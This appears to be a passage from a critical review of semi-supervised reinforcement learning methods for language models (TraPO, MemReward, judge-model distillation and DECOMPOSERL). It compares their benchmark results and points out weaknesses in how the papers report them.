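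Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the model's errors on unlabeled questions. The bound gets tighter as the model's answers to the same question become more consistent. The proof uses the share of rollouts that give the majority answer as an estimate of the probability of the correct answer. This assumes that the rollouts don't agree on a wrong answer, which is the failure that makes majority voting dangerous. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, that share is 1, but the probability may be close to 0.

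### What the labels were worth

The table gives the average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge, all for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training data | Mathematics | Science and general |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| 45,000 unlabeled, best label-free method for mathematics | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 labeled + 3,000 unlabeled, simple mixture | 40.0% | 49.7% |
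| 1,000 labeled + 3,000 unlabeled, TraPO | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| 4,000 labeled + 12,000 unlabeled, TraPO | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| 45,000 labeled | 45.5% | 57.3% |

TraPO's clearest success is at the smaller scale, where 3,000 questions without answers helped almost as much as the same questions with answers. Three more runs of this setup with the data in different orders averaged 42.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 2.6-point lead over the simple mixture is probably real. The paper doesn't report repeated runs for the competing methods.

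The evidence that TraPO with 4,000 labels beats training with 45,000 labels is much weaker than Yang and colleagues' abstract suggests. The abstract claims that TraPO wins on all benchmarks, but their table shows that it scored lower on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), at 24.3% against 25.1%, and on the AMC contest problems, at 60.0% against 62.0%. The two tied on the Minerva benchmark. The average difference of 0.1 points is a quarter of the standard deviation between runs at the smaller scale.

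The gain from adding labels had also nearly leveled off. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 labeled questions added 3.7 points, while the next 41,000 added only 2.4. Label-free training achieved most of the total improvement, going from 19.0% to 38.3%. That is about 7 points below the result with 45,000 labels, so a method needs to recover only a few points to match full supervision.

With 1,000 questions in total, the number of answers made no noticeable difference to accuracy. TraPO reached 39.7% with 125 answers, 40.6% with 250 and 39.1% with 500, and ordinary training with all 1,000 answers reached 39.4%. With 16,000 questions, TraPO's accuracy rose with the number of answers, from 44.1% with 2,000 to 45.6% with 4,000 and 45.9% with 8,000.

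A fair oracle for 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled questions would train on all 16,000 with their answers. The table omits that run and goes from 4,000 labels to 45,000, using a score the researchers took from another paper. The 45,000-label run probably also had less training time per question, since training on 45,000 labeled questions took about 57 hours on eight processors, compared with 25 hours for 4,000, or about a fifth as much time per question. Yang and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that many passes over a small, well-chosen set can beat fewer passes over a large one.

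### Tuning, computing cost and other models

TraPO needs fewer answers than ordinary training but no less computing time. With 4,000 questions, it took about 26 hours on eight processors, one hour more than ordinary training on the same questions with all the answers. The model still has to write eight rollouts for every unlabeled question, including those that the program rejects.

TraPO's advantage also depends on its settings. Accepting the top 50% of unlabeled questions by similarity instead of the top 10% lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 38.5%, below the result of training on the 1,000 labeled questions alone. Using only two passes of labeled training before adding unlabeled questions gave 39.2%. A developer with few answers needs more labeled questions to test settings. The researchers used a validation set to pick the best version of each model during training, and the counts of 1,000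 and 4,000 labels don't include those questions.

The appendix tables for these tests contain some irregularities. The run with a threshold of 1, in which only the top 10% by similarity can qualify, has exactly the same scores on all six mathematics benchmarks as a run in a different table that picked 10% at random. On the other three benchmarks, the two runs differ by exactly one point. At least one of the rows is probably a mistake. Several appendix scores on MATH-500, such as 79.7%, are impossible for a single attempt at 500 problems, which can only give multiples of 0.2%. They may be averages over runs that the paper doesn't describe. The scores in the main table don't have this problem.

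TraPO gained less on other models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.1% to 20.7%, compared with 19.6% for the best simple mixture. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 45.3% in mathematics, compared with 42.8% for majority voting and 47.3% for full labels. Outside mathematics, it scored 22.6%, far below the 32.1% with full labels. Yang and colleagues recommend TraPO mainly for models that already learn well from the labeled questions, because a model that barely improves on those has no useful learning pattern to match.

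### Predicting rewards from similar questions

TraPO decides which pseudo-labels to trust, while *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward predictor on the questions with answers. The initial policy writes rollouts for these questions, and a program stores each question, its reasoning and its final answer as points in a network. Links connect similar questions to each other, each question to its reasoning, and each piece of reasoning to its answer. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, learns to predict whether a rollout is correct. When the policy later writes a rollout for an unlabeled question, the program links that question to the most similar stored ones. The rollout gets a reward of 1 if its predicted probability of being correct exceeds one half.

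The average scores cover ten benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and programming, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. In all three runs, the policy trained with GRPO:

| Rewards | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards on 20%, rest discarded | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| True rewards on 20%, rest predicted | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True rewards on all (oracle) | 70.5 | 79.1 |

Luo and colleagues express these results as 96.6% and 97.3% of the oracle's performance. Every method looks good on that scale, since discarding the unlabeled four fifths of the data already gives 89.0% and 95.6%. MemReward closed 69% of the gap between that baseline and the oracle for the smaller model and 39% for the larger. The gains are statistically significant for both sizes, and the differences are more reliable than TraPO's because each method was run with six random seeds. On the larger model,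 a form of self-training that gave pseudo-rewards to the rollouts the policy was most confident in scored 72.6, worse than discarding the unlabeled data.

One of the paper's tests raises doubts about where the smaller model's gain comes from. When the researchers flipped a random half of the predicted rewards, which turns every prediction into a coin toss, the score fell by only 1.0 point. Random rewards on 80% of the data therefore still beat discarding that data by 4.4 points, so about four fifths of the gain didn't depend on the predictions being right. The run with discarded data may have made fewer or less varied updates, but the test can't confirm this. Predictions still matter when they are worse than chance, since flipping 90% of them lowered the score by 21 points. A useful comparison would be a run with coin-toss rewards for the larger model, where the total gain is only 1.3 points.

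As the policy changed over 410 training steps, the predictor's accuracy on the larger model stayed between 75% and 77%, although it had learned only from the initial policy's rollouts. Luo and colleagues drew the labeled and unlabeled questions at random from the same collections, which keeps distribution shift small. They also tested on benchmarks absent from the predictor's training, where MemReward came within 0.8 points of the oracle for both model sizes.

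### A stronger model as the judge

If a more capable language model is available, it can grade the unlabeled rollouts. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, show a judge model the student's reasoning and ask whether it is correct. They don't have the judge write an explanation. They read off the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word and calculate

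$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \frac{\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})}{\tau},$$

setting the reward to zero if the result falls below a cutoff. With $\tau = 1$ and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 0.75. A smaller $\tau$ pushes rewards toward 0 and 1, and $\tau = 0.5$ gives 0.9. The training loss is a weighted sum of losses from true rewards on labeled questions and judged rewards on unlabeled ones.

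A model with 125 million parameters solved 30.5% of a set of grade-school problems after training on true rewards alone, and 35.1% with judged rewards added. Adding another grader, which had already learned to rank solutions to this kind of problem, raised the score to 40.1%. Training with both graders and no true rewards gave 40.7%. That run still relied on some labels, because it began from a model trained to copy human-labeled solutions, and the added grader had trained on the same benchmark. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, judged rewards added only 1.3 points.

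True rewards mattered more for stability. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, three of the four runs with a single kind of reward and no true rewards collapsed, meaning their accuracy fell even though their rewards were high. None of the runs that included true rewards collapsed. The true reward can have a small weight. In the AIME experiments, Shen and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1 and the judge a weight of 0.9. On the 2024 exam, which has only 30 problems, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 16.7% with both kinds of reward, 15.5% with the judge alone and 10.7% with true rewards alone.

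These results show how to transfer an ability from a larger model to a smaller one. When no available model can judge the work reliably, a model's score is only another proxy for the work's quality.

### Verdicts on factual claims

In *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026), the label is a verdict on whether a document supports or refutes a claim, and the claims include biomedical and political ones. The model breaks each claim into smaller questions, answers them from the document, and gives a verdict. Seven rewards cover different qualities of this process, such as whether the questions overlap, and a larger language model scores several of these qualities.

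Three of the rewards depend on the correct verdict. For unlabeled claims, the researchers drop the reward that checks the verdict directly and replace the second with a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own verdicts. The third normally rewards questions that are needed to reach the correct verdict, but for unlabeled claims it rewards any question whose removal changes the verdict.

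A 7-billion-parameter model trained with correct verdicts for 10% of the claims averaged 84.6% on nine familiar benchmarks and 69.7% on two unfamiliar ones. Trained with all the verdicts, it averaged 86.3% and 69.8%. Before this training, it scored 83.7% and 68.5%, using the better of two prompts for each group of benchmarks. Training with 10% of the verdicts therefore added about one point on each group, and training with all of them added 2.6 and 1.3 points.

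The researchers used the verdicts of all the claims, including the 90% treated as unlabeled, to choose the training set. They removed claims that were too easy for an existing fact-checking model or whose verdicts looked wrong, then balanced the numbers of supported and refuted claims. Someone starting with unlabeled claims couldn't select them this way.

Majority voting is riskier with two possible verdicts than with numerical answers. Suppose a model solves a math problem correctly 40% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. The correct answer usually wins the vote. With only two verdicts, all the wrong rollouts agree, so if the model is right 40% of the time, the wrong verdict usually wins.

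### When the label is an expert's judgment

Once someone has worked out that a question's answer is 40, a program can grade any number of rollouts for it with almost no further effort. TraPO's 1,000 labels therefore provided 8,000 true rewards in each pass through the data. If an expert had to spend 30 minutes grading each rollout, one pass would take 4,000 hours. These experiments have few questions with known answers but many true rewards, whereas the 2016 proposal assumed that each true reward was hard to obtain.

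Some expert judgments can serve as answer keys. A specialist's diagnosis for a set of symptoms, or a fact-checker's verdict on a claim, applies to the question itself, so it stays valid for every attempt a model makes. The methods in this section could help in these cases if the expert's answer is reliable and a program can tell when two answers are the same. Majority voting also depends on being able to match answers this way.

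When experts grade individual pieces of work, they have to judge each new piece separately. Two proofs or two treatment plans can both be good without matching, so there is no majority answer to compute and no pass rate for TraPO to track. A reward predictor or a judge model can still supply scores, but the true rewards needed to check and correct those scores are expensive again. Luo and colleagues leave expert-graded mathematical proofs to future work.

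Their tests with other kinds of reward give a hint about how much of the benefit might remain. They used the same 20% budget with the larger Qwen2.5 model:

| Task | Source of the reward | 20% labeled only | MemReward | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Language-model judge | 36.7 | 39.6 | 44.9 | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preferences | 57.3 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | Overlap with a reference answer | 39.4 | 42.1 | 47.2 | 35% |

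The same model closed a little more of the gap, 39%, on the verifiable benchmarks. Even the human-preference test measures how accurately the model matches recorded choices, so each choice apparently serves as an answer key. A closer test would have experts grade a small share of a model's new work throughout training, record the hours they spend, and have other experts judge the final policy.
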